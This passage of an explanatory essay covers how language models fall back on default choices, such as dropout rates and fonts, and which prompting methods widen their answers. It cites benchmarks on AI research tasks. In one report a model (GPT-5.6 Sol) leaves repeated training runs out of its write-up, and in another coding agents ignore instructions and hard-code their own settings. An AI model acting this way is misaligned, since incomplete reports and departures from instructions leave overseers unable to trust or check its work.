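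The researchers also tried changing the temperature after removing all three sources of variety from AIRA-Greedy, but this had no effect on the share of attempts that won medals. Higher temperatures improved only a ranking based on head-to-head comparisons between agents.

### How a default can outlast its reason

Dropout is a sensible setting that can become a poor one when training changes. It was developed for networks trained on the same images many times, often for hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data), and this repetition makes overfitting likely.

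Developers usually train large language models for a single epoch on an enormous amount of text. Each batch is new to the model, so memorizing earlier batches helps little with the next one, and dropout has little overfitting to prevent. At a rate of 0.1, it still discards about a tenth of the values it is applied to at every step.

GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, used dropout anyway. Raschka, quoted by Thomas, assumes that GPT-2 inherited the setting from the original transformer, the network design it was based on. Most later language models omitted dropout, but apparently without a thorough study of whether that was right.

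In *Drop Dropout on Single Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) compared dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. They trained BERT-base, which learns to fill in missing words, and two sizes of Pythia, which predicts the next token, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They also tried "early dropout", which applies dropout only during the first 35 per cent of training.

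The models did better without dropout in tests of language modelling, grammar, question answering and drawing inferences from text. Early dropout was also worse than none. The largest of these models is tiny by current standards, but the result agrees with the practice of developers of much larger models, who were already training without dropout.

Thomas encountered the old default when he trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, using code based on Raschka's book. The settings file included a dropout rate of 10 per cent. Setting it to zero reduced the loss on test data, the average −log p per token, from 3.692 to 3.641, equivalent to making each correct token about 5 per cent more probable. Training also finished about 15 minutes sooner, in a little over three hours. Thomas ran each version only once, so part of the improvement may be due to chance.

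A language model that writes a dropout rate of 0.1 into a single-epoch training script would be repeating advice meant for training over many epochs. Nobody appears to have measured how often current models do this. A model could also make the opposite mistake, copying the newer convention of zero dropout into a program that trains for many epochs on a small dataset, where overfitting is a problem. The choice should depend on the number of epochs in both cases, so a user who states that number gives the model a reason to depart from the convention.

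### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Some of the failures above involve models that are now old or were never among the strongest. The best models of late 2026 choose experiments much more efficiently. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from programming. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent wrote the program, ran it and reported the results.

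The benchmark has eight machine-learning research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning existing models. Each attempt could use one GPU for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent under the same limits, and the best expert attempt on each task was the standard.

The main measure is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the ratio had doubled about every three months since December 2025. OpenAI's older o1 had a ratio of 0.07. Models of that generation often found one solution that worked and then only varied its hyperparameters.

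Jaffe and Sherburn also examined how original the solutions were. They had a language model with web access search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four groups:

- *Tuned* submissions followed an existing recipe or library default, perhaps with adjusted hyperparameters.
- *Composed* submissions combined published components in a new way.
- *Modified* submissions changed the structure of at least one component.
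- *Invented* submissions included a component that did not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 submissions were Invented. Most submissions from runs with less than half the experts' efficiency were Tuned, while most from more efficient runs were Composed. Of the human experts' submissions, 20 per cent were Tuned, 72 per cent Composed, 8 per cent Modified and none Invented. Even strong research on these tasks therefore consisted mostly of familiar parts, though the weaker runs more often stopped at a single known recipe.

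These tasks suit a wide search because each attempt gets a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. The models mostly didn't do this, and Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. When many values of a setting work about equally well, as with the dropout rate, the value that scores best may do so only because of the seed.

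Relying on familiar methods is a fault when the task is to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research organization Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to devise a new method for the later stages of a language model's training, with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The standard was SDPO, a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

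Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's improvement after adjustment for slower training, or 35 per cent on a generous assessment, and Sol seems to have copied it from earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, and Sol left these reruns out of its write-up.

A preference for familiar ideas does not fully explain the result. Owen and Bye also report on two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, that had probably learned about SDPO in training. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several poor results. Both still fell short of the original, even though they did not have to come up with the idea.

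## Prompts that ask for one less typical answer

When the default is likely to work poorly, the easiest remedy is to reword the request. Most users want a single answer per call and repeat the call if they need more, which is called one-at-a-time prompting. A reworded request can move the model to a different value or spread its answers over several values across repeated calls, and a single call isn't enough to tell which happened. A different value is enough for someone whose network overfits at a dropout rate of 0.2, but someone who wants twenty classifiers to compare needs answers that vary.

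### Ten prompts on the same five choices

The most systematic comparison comes from Jang and colleagues, who tried ten prompts on GPT-4o. The model had to choose among options with stated odds:

- a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely
- a fair coin
- two options with odds of 70 and 30 per cent
- five options with two peaks, at 40, 10, 0, 10 and 40 per cent
- five options with one leader, at 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 per cent.

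Eight of the prompts asked for one answer per call, with 200 calls per task at temperature 1. The other two asked for many answers or a full set of probabilities in one call. These are the total-variation distances from the target:

| Prompt | 1 to 5 | Coin | 70/30 | Two peaks | One leader | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.743 | 0.475 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.52 |
| Report of the model's own past answers | 0.655 | 0.305 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.47 |
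| Apology for unclear instructions, then the target | 0.685 | 0.295 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.48 |
| Report of past answers, worded as about "the assistant" | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| Naming mode collapse | 0.580 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.780 | 0.600 | 0.52 |
| Twenty examples in the target proportions | 0.650 | 0.485 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.460 | 0.50 |
| Four silent reasoning steps | 0.700 | 0.110 | 0.300 | 0.520 | 0.500 | 0.43 |
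| A written-out sampling procedure | 0.700 | 0.435 | 0.300 | 0.460 | 0.490 | 0.48 |
| A list of 20 answers in one call | 0.000 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.03 |
| Probabilities, from which software draws | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.03 |

A model that always gave the most likely answer would score 0.80, 0.50, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.50 on the five tasks. Of the 40 results for the one-answer prompts, 19 exactly match the score for their task. Only two are below 0.20, and no prompt scored that low on more than one task.

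GPT-4o dates from 2024, and some newer models do better. With the plain request, the mean distance was about 0.29 for GPT-5.4, 0.35 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jang and colleagues did not try the other seven one-answer prompts on these models, so a prompt that failed on GPT-4o might work on one of them.

The table covers synthetic choices with stated odds, not code. It is good evidence that rewording the prompt did little to spread GPT-4o's answers, but it doesn't show how well rewording moves a model to a more suitable value.

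### Asking for something unusual

Most users would probably start with a request such as "Choose a dropout rate that most tutorials would not use" or "Draw the charts with a library that few programmers would think of". These requests are meant to make the usual choice less likely without naming a replacement.

None of the ten prompts tests this wording, and there is little evidence from code. In the tuning runs by Ferreira and colleagues, the model stayed close to its starting point even when told to be "creative but principled". When Jangra and Muresan asked for a different solution each time, the model's solutions came much closer to human variety in overall approach than in data structures.

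A general request for originality may therefore change the most visible parts of a program and leave the small choices alone. The model might give the classifier an odd architecture and inventive variable names but still set the dropout rate to 0.2. It might also fail in the opposite way and choose an extreme value such as 0.9, which will probably stop the network learning much.

A more specific request reduces both risks: "Choose a dropout rate between 0.1 and 0.6 that differs from the usual one for this kind of network. Keep everything else conventional." The user still needs a basis for the range, such as earlier experiments on similar networks.

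### Naming the bias

The next step is to describe the model's bias in the prompt: "Models set the dropout rate to 0.2 in nine out of ten programs like this one. Choose without that bias." This assumes that the model can correct a bias when the prompt points it out.

Three of the ten prompts asked for one less typical answer. The most detailed told GPT-4o how it had answered before, for example that it had answered 3 in 94.5 per cent of 200 runs, and asked it to match the target. The mean distance fell only from 0.52 to 0.47, and all of the improvement came from the coin and the even choice from 1 to 5. The same kind of report about "the assistant" helped less.

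The third prompt named mode collapse and told the model to counteract it. The mean distance was the same as for the plain request, but the results on individual tasks changed a lot. The distance fell to 0.125 on the 70/30 choice and rose to 0.78 on the choice with two peaks. On the two-peak task, the distance can exceed 0.60 only if the model often picks one of the three middle options, which should be rare or absent, so the model had overcorrected.

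This is to be expected because every call contains the same warning, and nothing in it indicates which calls should change. Suppose 90 per cent of programs use 0.2 and the user would prefer 40 per cent. Five in every nine of the calls that would have produced 0.2 then have to produce something else, while the other four stay the same. If the warning is too weak, nearly all the calls keep 0.2, and if it is strong enough to change one call, it may change nearly all of them.

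Failure shows up over repeated calls, either as an unchanged share for 0.2 or as a new value that is almost as dominant.

### Forbidding the usual value

"Do not use a dropout rate of 0.2" is clearer, and a script can check whether the model obeyed. Jang and colleagues tested such bans on random choices, again with GPT-4o and 200 calls each:

| Choice | Favourite before the ban | Favourite after the ban | Options that appeared, before and after |
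|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42, in 78% of answers | 37, in 52% | 15 of 100, then 20 of 99 |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7, in 97% | 3, in 71% | 4 of 10, then 7 of 9 |
| Letter of the alphabet | G, in 47% | K, in 16% | 16 of 26, then 22 of 25 |

The model never gave the forbidden answer. Forbidding 42 moved 52 per cent of the answers to 37, which Jang and colleagues take as a sign that the problem isn't tied to one number. But the share of answers going to the most common value fell by about 26 to 31 percentage points in all three cases, so the bans also spread the answers somewhat. These tests also used synthetic choices rather than code.

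In the invented batch of 200 classifiers, 74 per cent used a dropout rate of 0.2, 16 per cent used 0.3, 7 per cent used 0.1 and 3 per cent used 0.5. If a ban removed 0.2 and the other rates kept their proportions, 0.3 would rise to 62 per cent, 0.1 to 27 and 0.5 to 12. The effective number of options would increase only from 2.2 to 2.5, and the ban would have excluded a good rate.

A ban makes most sense when the user has already tried the value. It also works better with a reason, which can show whether to go higher or lower. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide for its Claude models, recommends explaining a ban on ellipses by saying that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. A user could similarly write, "I have trained this network at 0.2 and it still overfits, so use a different rate." The reason points towards a higher rate, while a ban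 without it fits 0.1 equally well.

### Bans in web design

Such bans in code are best documented in web design, because a model that builds a page has to write a font name and colour values into it. Anthropic's *Improving frontend design through Skills* (2025) says that a request without design guidance usually produces the Inter font, a purple gradient on a white background and very little animation. It attributes this to safe design choices dominating the web pages in the training data, but gives no counts.

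The company's remedy is a prompt of about 400 tokens that combines all three approaches so far. It asks for distinctive designs, tells the model that its designs tend to be generic, and forbids Inter, Roboto, Arial, system fonts, purple gradients on white and predictable layouts. With its usual fonts banned, the model had begun to overuse another, so the prompt ends with a warning that it still tends to converge on other common choices, such as the font Space Grotesk.

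The prompting advice itself may have made Space Grotesk more common. *Prompting for frontend aesthetics* (Rajasekaran, 2025), an earlier Anthropic guide with the same general prompt, also offers a shorter prompt about fonts alone. That shorter prompt recommends Space Grotesk, as does the version in the later article. Neither guide tests whether the recommendation had this effect. A user who combined the general prompt with the font prompt would be both discouraging and recommending the same font.

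The earlier guide also recommends Fraunces, a serif font. *Claude Design, One Week In*, from the design newsletter Muzli, reports that the later Claude Opus 4.7 had a new house style of cream backgrounds, terracotta accents and serif fonts resembling Fraunces. *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat* quotes the instructions for Anthropic's design tool, which list Fraunces as overused alongside Inter and Arial. A list of bans therefore needs updating as models change. OpenAI's *Frontend prompt instructions* also include bans, forbidding gradient orbs and cards inside other cards.

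Telling Opus 4.7 not to use the cream in its new style also moves it to another fixed palette, according to jc-aiwiki's *claude prompting best practices*, a set of third-party notes. Muzli reports the same and recommends specifying a concrete alternative, such as pale silver-grey tones that deepen into blue-grey. Anthropic similarly advises users to say what they want rather than what they don't want, though that advice is about text formatting.

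A prompt can name a concrete alternative, such as "Use a dropout rate of 0.35". This reliably changes the model's answer but doesn't make its answers more varied, and the user has to make the choice that the model was supposed to make.

The evidence for this advice is weak by the standards of the ten-prompt comparison. Anthropic shows three pairs of pages made with and without the instructions, and leaves readers to judge the improvement by eye. Nobody has published font counts from several hundred repeated requests. The examples support the claim that the instructions change a page, but not that they make many pages differ from one another.

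### The outputs a model never sees

A more ambitious version of Anthropic's design instructions, copied in Mintlify's *frontend design*, says that no two designs should be the same and that the model must never converge on common choices across generations. Justin Wetch objected that a model cannot avoid repeating outputs it never sees. Each request normally starts a fresh conversation, so the model has no record of the first forty-nine pages when it designs the fiftieth.

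The objection is right that without a record of earlier outputs, the model can't check whether Space Grotesk has already appeared thirty times. But the instruction could still vary the fonts if it made the model's probabilities more even, because sampling would then pick different fonts in different calls. The results for GPT-4o suggest that instructions rarely even out the probabilities very much, so providing a record seems more promising.

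The user can list the values already tried in the prompt, for example, "I have already tried dropout rates of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Choose one that I have not tried." This is more specific than a general request for variety, and a script can check whether the model's answer repeats a listed value.

### Denial prompting

Lu, Wang and colleagues applied a similar idea to programming techniques in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (2024). Their method, denial prompting, begins with an ordinary solution to a programming problem. A language model identifies the techniques in that solution, such as a kind of loop or data structure, and the next prompt forbids one of them. Each further round bans another technique, so the model has to keep finding new ways to solve the problem.

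The researchers used the method to build NeoCoder, a benchmark based on 199 problems from the contest site Codeforces. They checked whether each new program was correct and obeyed the bans, and whether it used techniques absent from a set of human solutions. GPT-4 did best but was less creative than humans by their measure. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

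Denial prompting avoids the problem of unseen outputs because each prompt includes the bans from earlier rounds, but every ban leaves fewer ways to solve the task. Some bans also produce only superficial changes, since a programmer who can't use one kind of loop can often write the same algorithm with another. The prompt has failed if the program breaks, uses a banned technique, or repeats an old method in a slightly different form.

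With dropout rates, the later rounds could do harm, because once 0.1 to 0.6 are ruled out, most of the remaining rates are bad. When the sensible values run out, the user is better off stopping or moving on to a setting that matters more.

### Showing examples

Examples give the model something to imitate besides its usual answer. A prompt might include three classifiers that worked on similar data, with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.35 and 0.5, and ask for a new classifier that suits the current task.

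In the ten-prompt comparison, examples hardly helped. Giving GPT-4o twenty answers, shuffled and in exactly the right proportions, reduced its mean distance only from 0.52 to 0.50.

Examples of whole networks may work differently, because they contain parts that a model can recombine. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Neural Network Generation*, Duvvuri, Vysyaraju and colleagues (2025) tested how many examples to include in a prompt. They used DeepSeek Coder 7B, a small model they had fine-tuned on network code. They gave it the code and accuracy of one main network and one to six supporting networks, and asked for an improved network that combined their best features. They drew the supporting networks at random from a group of strong ones.

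They trained 1,900 of the resulting networks for one epoch each on six image datasets. The last three columns below show average accuracy. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories of small pictures, and ImageNette has ten categories of larger ones.

| Supporting networks | Networks trained | All six datasets | CIFAR-100 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,268 | 51.5% | 14.5% | 44.2% |
| 2 | 306 | 49.8% | 7.4% | 36.4% |
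| 3 | 103 | 53.1% | 26.1% | 42.5% |
| 4 | 102 | 47.3% | 10.8% | 29.8% |
| 5 | 121 | 43.0% | 10.5% | 18.2% |

With six supporting networks, only 7 of 3,394 attempts produced a valid network.

Duvvuri and colleagues recommend three example networks, but the overall advantage of three comes entirely from CIFAR-100. On the other five datasets, the average was 58.9 per cent with one example and 58.5 per cent with three. The abstract also attributes a gain of 6.5 points on a dataset of faces to three examples, but the detailed results show that gain with two examples and a small loss with three. Comparing networks after one epoch of training also favours those that learn quickly, which may not be the best after full training.

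The findings on variety are more relevant here, though less precise. When the prompt included one supporting example, the networks that the researchers examined were simple sequences of layers modelled on AlexNet, a well-known image network from 2012. With three examples, some networks combined AlexNet's large final layers with shortcut connections from ResNet, a later design. The paper describes only a few of these hybrids, one of which has a conventional fixed dropout rate of 0.5. It also doesn't count how many kinds of network each prompt produced.

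The collapse at six examples is probably specific to this model and set-up, so there is little reason to treat six as a general limit. Seven networks of roughly 500 tokens each total about 3,500 tokens, which current models handle easily.

The main risk with examples is that the model copies them. If all the sample classifiers have a dropout rate of 0.5, the new one may well have the same rate. Anthropic recommends making examples varied enough that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns. To test for copying, a user can change only the dropout rates in the examples and see whether the rate in the answer changes to match.

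### Changing the wording between calls

In the network study, each prompt contained a different random selection of examples, so some of the variety may have come from the changing prompts. Jang and colleagues deliberately varied the prompts in simulated surveys, where the model answers as a person with a given age, income and political leaning. They randomized the order of the answer options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the personal details. GPT-4o's mean distance from real survey results fell from 0.46 to 0.36 with the same number of calls, and almost all of the improvement came from varying the answer order and the question phrasing.

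They also asked four smaller models open questions, such as a person's occupation or main news source. Drawing one of ten paraphrases for each call multiplied the effective number of answers by about 2.7 on average. Changing only the spaces and punctuation had almost no effect. The paraphrases helped most when the original wording gave very similar answers, but they reduced variety in two of the 20 combinations of model and question.

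A user who wants code for a classifier could write ten versions of the request and pick one at random for each call. Nobody appears to have tested whether this varies the dropout rates that models choose. It plausibly would, because Narula and colleagues found that even an irrelevant label in a prompt changed how often models chose a particular algorithm.

The model may favour a single value for each paraphrase, in which case ten paraphrases yield at most about ten values. A paraphrase can also change the task by accident. For example, "a quick classifier" suggests a smaller network than "a classifier". If all the large dropout rates come from one paraphrase, the user should check whether it still describes the same task.

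### Asking for reasoning first

Asking the model to reason before it answers is meant to keep it from defaulting to the usual value. One such prompt is "Before writing any code, explain what the size of the dataset, the size of the network and the number of epochs imply for the dropout rate. Then choose one rate."

Two of the ten prompts used reasoning. One told GPT-4o to silently consider the target, identify the options and imagine a random draw, then report the result. This prompt had the lowest mean of the one-answer prompts, 0.43, but most of the improvement came from the coin.

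The other prompt spelled out a standard sampling method. The model had to write a random number between 0 and 1, then look up the corresponding option. On the 70/30 choice, any number below 0.70 meant the first option. The method is correct, but the model's numbers weren't random. They clustered around 0.46 and never rose above 0.65, so the model chose the first option all 200 times.

On two of the other tasks, the model's final answer often did not match its own number. On the task with five options and one leader, it matched in only 20 per cent of cases. A user who saw only the explanation would think the model had followed a sound procedure.

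Most people who ask for a dropout rate, though, want one that suits the task rather than a random one, and reasoning has worked better for that purpose. In tests by Twist and colleagues, reasoning led models to choose more suitable programming languages, but sometimes didn't increase variety. Reasoning can therefore help someone who needs one suitable program but may not help someone who needs twenty different ones.

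Simply asking a model to think may also add little. Anthropic says its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, always have thinking mode on. Specifying what the reasoning should cover is more useful.

If the model explains 0.2 as "a standard choice", that is a sign of failure, because the same explanation would fit any classifier. It is more convincing if the model explains how the amount of data or the number of epochs affects the rate. Even then, the model may be justifying a value it would have given anyway. If it mentions the facts of each task but gives the same rate for very different tasks, the reasoning probably isn't affecting the choice.

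### Supplying task facts

Describing the specific problem may work better than any instruction to be original. A prompt could include these details: "The training set has 500 images, each hidden layer has 2,048 units, and training lasts 200 epochs. At a dropout rate of 0.2, accuracy is 99 per cent on the training data and 81 per cent on new data." The model is less likely to choose a standard tutorial value after this prompt than after a bare request for a classifier, because few tutorials describe such a problem. The gap between the two accuracies also shows that the network is overfitting.

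Earlier results on code are mixed. A prompt that stressed saving memory eliminated recursion from the tree programs that Narula and colleagues collected, but stating the input size did not stop the same settings from recurring in the GPU kernels that Redko and colleagues studied. This may be because saving memory rules out recursion fairly directly, while the best thread count for a given input is harder to infer. If so, a prompt should state the consequence as well as the fact, as the accuracy figures do here.

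When the choice is a library, the relevant facts are which one the project already uses and why. For example, a user could write, "The rest of this project uses Polars, and the tables have 200 million rows. Use Polars here, following the attached documentation for the installed version." This prompt leaves little unspecified. The documentation matters because the model's training data may describe an older version. The model can still import pandas, or import Polars and call functions that the installed version no longer has.

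### When agents ignore the documentation

Long projects make this kind of failure more likely. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts by the research group Lossfunk to have AI agents produce a machine-learning paper with little human help. Gemini 2.5 Pro agents planned the work, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote and ran the programs using Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three of the four attempts failed.

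The agents repeatedly chose familiar tools over the ones in their instructions:

- They used an outdated command for making files available on Modal, a cloud computing service, although they had current documentation and explicit instructions.
- For a project on the card game Hanabi, the instructions said to search for the most recent version of a library. The agent skipped the search and installed an old release of a DeepMind library that nobody maintains any more.
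- They loaded the usual "prompt" and "response" columns from a safety dataset and at first ignored a separate field that held the context of each request.
- A prompt mentioned modern machine-learning practices, and the agent responded by rewriting an existing TensorFlow program in PyTorch. The rewrite introduced several new errors.

The last case also shows the risk of vague requests. Asking for something "modern" encouraged the model to use the most popular library, but the project needed the one that the original program already used.

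Trehan and Chopra kept details such as libraries and datasets out of the early planning so that the agents wouldn't commit to a familiar option too soon. They then supplied the specific library instructions and documentation when an agent had to write the code. Anthropic recommends something similar with its "skills", files of instructions that a model loads only when a task needs them.

When a program failed, the agent often treated the library as the cause, even if the error was unrelated, and went back to the outdated version. In the Hanabi project, it replaced a correct import with the outdated one after an unrelated failure. The agent had already used the right information, so missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Trehan and Chopra attribute the behaviour to training data, which is plausible, but they didn't test this.

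Their account is based on observing four projects, with no runs to isolate the effect of each change. The coding models are also from 2025. The account is still useful for knowing what to look for. The familiar library tends to return after an error, so that is when to recheck the imports and version numbers.

Hyperparameters had a similar problem. As the sessions grew longer, the coding agent stopped consulting the plan and wrote its own values into the programs, so the researchers were unsure what each experiment had tested. They put the settings in a configuration file and referred to it in every task prompt, but the agent still didn't always follow the instructions. At least with a dropout rate, the lapse is easy to find, because if every program should read the rate from the file, any number written directly after `Dropout(` is one the agent chose.

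## Prompts that ask for several answers or a distribution

When a user repeats a request for one dropout rate, every call starts from the same text and tends to produce the same value. Asking for five rates in one call lets the model avoid repeats, because it writes each rate after the earlier ones.

Asking for several answers at once also changes which reply is most typical. Suppose a model gives 0.2 in 90 per cent of single answers. Five separate calls would all give 0.2 about 59 per cent of the time. But a list of five 0.2s would be a very odd reply to a request for five rates, so even a model that always gives its most likely reply will usually list different values.

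In verbalized sampling, the user asks in one call for several answers with a probability for each, then chooses among them. Zhang and colleagues proposed the method to counter the narrowing that they attribute to typicality bias. They consider a model that has collapsed completely and always gives its most likely reply. If the user asks for one joke, the model returns the base model's most likely joke. If the user asks for five jokes, it returns a list that doesn't show whether one joke is more common than another. If the user asks for five jokes with probabilities, it returns a list with weights, which can match the base model's proportions. Their proof shows only that such a reply could contain the right proportions, so experiments have to test whether a real model states them accurately.

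### Verbalized sampling step by step

For a dropout rate, the method could look like this:

1. Ask for a set: "Propose five dropout rates for the hidden layer of this classifier. Next to each, write a probability between 0 and 1 for how likely you would be to choose it. Return only a JSON list." (JSON is a text format that programs can read easily.)
2. Discard any rate outside the allowed range.
3. Divide the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1.
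4. Have a program draw one rate according to these probabilities.
5. Ask the model, in a new call, to write the classifier with that rate, and check that the code uses it.

Separating the choice from the writing keeps the cost down, since the model lists five numbers instead of writing five programs.

Zhang and colleagues mostly asked for five candidates per call, or 20 when the answers were short. For poems, they tried between 1 and 20 candidates, and longer lists increased variety but lowered quality somewhat. A longer list of dropout rates probably lowers quality less, because numbers are much easier to write than poems. The researchers also tried seven definitions of the number next to each answer, including a percentage and a "confidence" score, and none was consistently best.

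A prompt can also push the model towards less common answers by asking only for those with a probability below a threshold, such as 0.10. In tests on writing, lower thresholds generally gave more variety. On short factual questions, GPT-4.1 covered the most valid answers with a threshold of about 0.1 and slightly fewer at 0.01. With thresholds below 0.01, models often returned nothing. The share of correct answers tended to fall as the threshold dropped.

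A probability threshold works less well for dropout rates than for stories. If the sensible rates all have probabilities of 0.10 or more, a model that follows the threshold has to suggest either harmless in-between values such as 0.35 or extreme ones such as 0.9.

### A worked draw

Suppose a model proposes the five rates below. The probabilities are invented.

| Dropout rate | Stated probability | Random numbers that select it |
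|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.55 to 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.85 to 1.00 |

The program assigns each rate a part of the interval from 0 to 1 that is as long as the rate's probability. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1. Here the number is 0.81, which falls between 0.75 and 0.85, so the program selects a dropout rate of 0.4. In Python, `random.choices(rates, weights=probabilities)` does all of this.

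Over many draws, the effective number of options would be about 4.6, compared with 2.2 in the invented batch of 200 single answers. A rate of 0.2 would still be the most common, but it would make up 35 per cent of the draws instead of 74 per cent.

A random draw makes sense when each user or run needs one rate and the rates should vary. Someone who wants to train several networks and keep the best should instead try each of the five rates once, because twenty draws from this table would include 0.2 about seven times.

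### Why a program should make the draw

A model can write the table and still fail to sample from it accurately. In tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o's random numbers clustered near the middle of the range. If a model's numbers did the same here, the table above would mostly give 0.2, and rates of 0.4 and 0.5 would rarely come up.

Newer models have the same weakness. Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, to act as a security patrol and choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. The prompt, which they repeated 1,024 times, explained that the patrol had to choose evenly to avoid being exploited. An attacker who knew the patrol's habits would attack the server it inspected least. This attack would succeed 75 per cent of the time against a patrol that chose evenly, but between 96.6 and 99.9 per cent of the time against the models.

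Letting the model write and run code for the draw helps only if the environment gives each run different random numbers. In tests by Gu and colleagues, Gemini models wrote reasonable Python code, but separate runs kept producing the same few values, probably because the environment restarted with the same random seed for each call. Telling the models to take the seed from the current time fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always write the line that sets the seed. Even with that line, calls that run at almost the same moment can give related results. The researchers suggest using a random-number generator that keeps running between calls. For a dropout rate, the script that calls the model can do this in a few lines and also record each draw.

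### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models, nearly all from 2025. Three of the tasks were creative: continuing a poem, writing a story from an opening line, and telling a joke on a given topic. Each method produced 30 answers per prompt. To measure variety, the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how much the answers differed on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored their quality. These are the results for GPT-4.1, with all scores out of 100:

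| Task and measure | One answer per call | Five per call | Five with probabilities | Reasoning, then five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, variety | 10.6 | 10.6 | 15.2 | 25.6 |
| Poems, quality | 68.6 | 65.6 | 63.7 | 60.5 |
| Stories, variety | 19.0 | 27.8 | 29.2 | 34.8 |
| Stories, quality | 59.7 | 54.9 | 54.5 | 54.9 |
| Jokes, variety | 27.0 | 58.0 | 60.2 | 60.8 |
| Jokes, quality | 84.3 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 83.0 |

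Across the creative tasks, the paper reports 1.6 to 2.1 times the variety of single requests. It describes quality as comparable, but GPT-4.1's poems and stories lost about five points of quality. Other models did better. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's poems rose from 13.4 to 28.2 in variety with almost the same quality, and when the model reasoned first, their quality rose from 65.6 to 73.4. Larger models generally gained more variety and lost less quality than smaller ones.

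Human raters agreed that the answers varied more. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), ratings for pairs of poems rose from 1.90 with single requests to 2.39 with verbalized sampling. Ratings rose from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories and from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes.

Tests on Tulu 3 show that changing the prompt can recover some of the variety that seems lost in later training. After preference training, the model's poems kept about two-thirds of the base model's variety with verbalized sampling, but less than a quarter when each prompt asked for a single poem.

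Much of the benefit comes from asking for several answers, even without probabilities. For jokes, a plain list raised GPT-4.1's variety from 27.0 to 58.0, and adding probabilities raised it only 2.2 points more. The pattern was similar for 40 questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state. Over 100 answers per question, asking for one answer at a time found 10 per cent of the correct answers on average, plain lists found 64 per cent, and lists with probabilities (verbalized sampling) found 67 per cent. Nearly all the single answers were correct, as were 96 per cent of the answers from either kind of list. For poems, a plain list did not increase GPT-4.1's variety, but adding probabilities did. Choosing a dropout rate is more like naming a US state than writing a poem, so a plain list would probably provide most of the variety, and the probabilities would mainly be useful for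 weighting a random draw from the list.

One experiment tested whether the extra variety made the output more useful as training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition maths problems with each method, and the researchers trained three small models on the results. The models' average score on three maths benchmarks was 32.8 per cent before training. It fell to 30.6 per cent after training on problems from single requests, but rose to 34.3 per cent with plain lists and 36.1 per cent with verbalized sampling.

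The researchers also checked whether verbalized sampling affected factual accuracy or refusals of harmful requests. On 300 factual questions, the answer with the highest stated probability was correct 32.9 per cent of the time, against 31.0 per cent for a single request. On 353 harmful requests, the models refused 97.5 per cent of the time with verbalized sampling and 98.2 per cent without it.

None of the reported experiments tested code or hyperparameters. An appendix contains a prompt for inventing programming problems, but the paper gives no results for it, and inventing a problem is a different task from choosing a program's settings. The results on short answers with many valid options are encouraging, but they are only indirect evidence that verbalized sampling would widen the choice of dropout rates.

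### Giving the model a random number

Someone who has only a chat window can supply the randomness in the prompt. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3 models a random number between 0 and 1 and asked them to turn it into a choice. Models with at least four billion parameters chose evenly among ten digits, according to a standard statistical test. The four sizes that passed had identical test results, which suggests that they all converted the numbers correctly. A 32-billion-parameter model also followed unequal odds of 20, 40, 30 and 10 per cent for four directions. Current models can evidently do the arithmetic in the worked draw but lack a random number to start from.

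For a dropout rate, the user could ask for the table and then send a second message: "My random number is 0.81. Which rate does it select?" The number can't influence the probabilities because the user sends it after the table. An online random-number generator is good enough, but a number the user makes up is not, because people also favour certain numbers.

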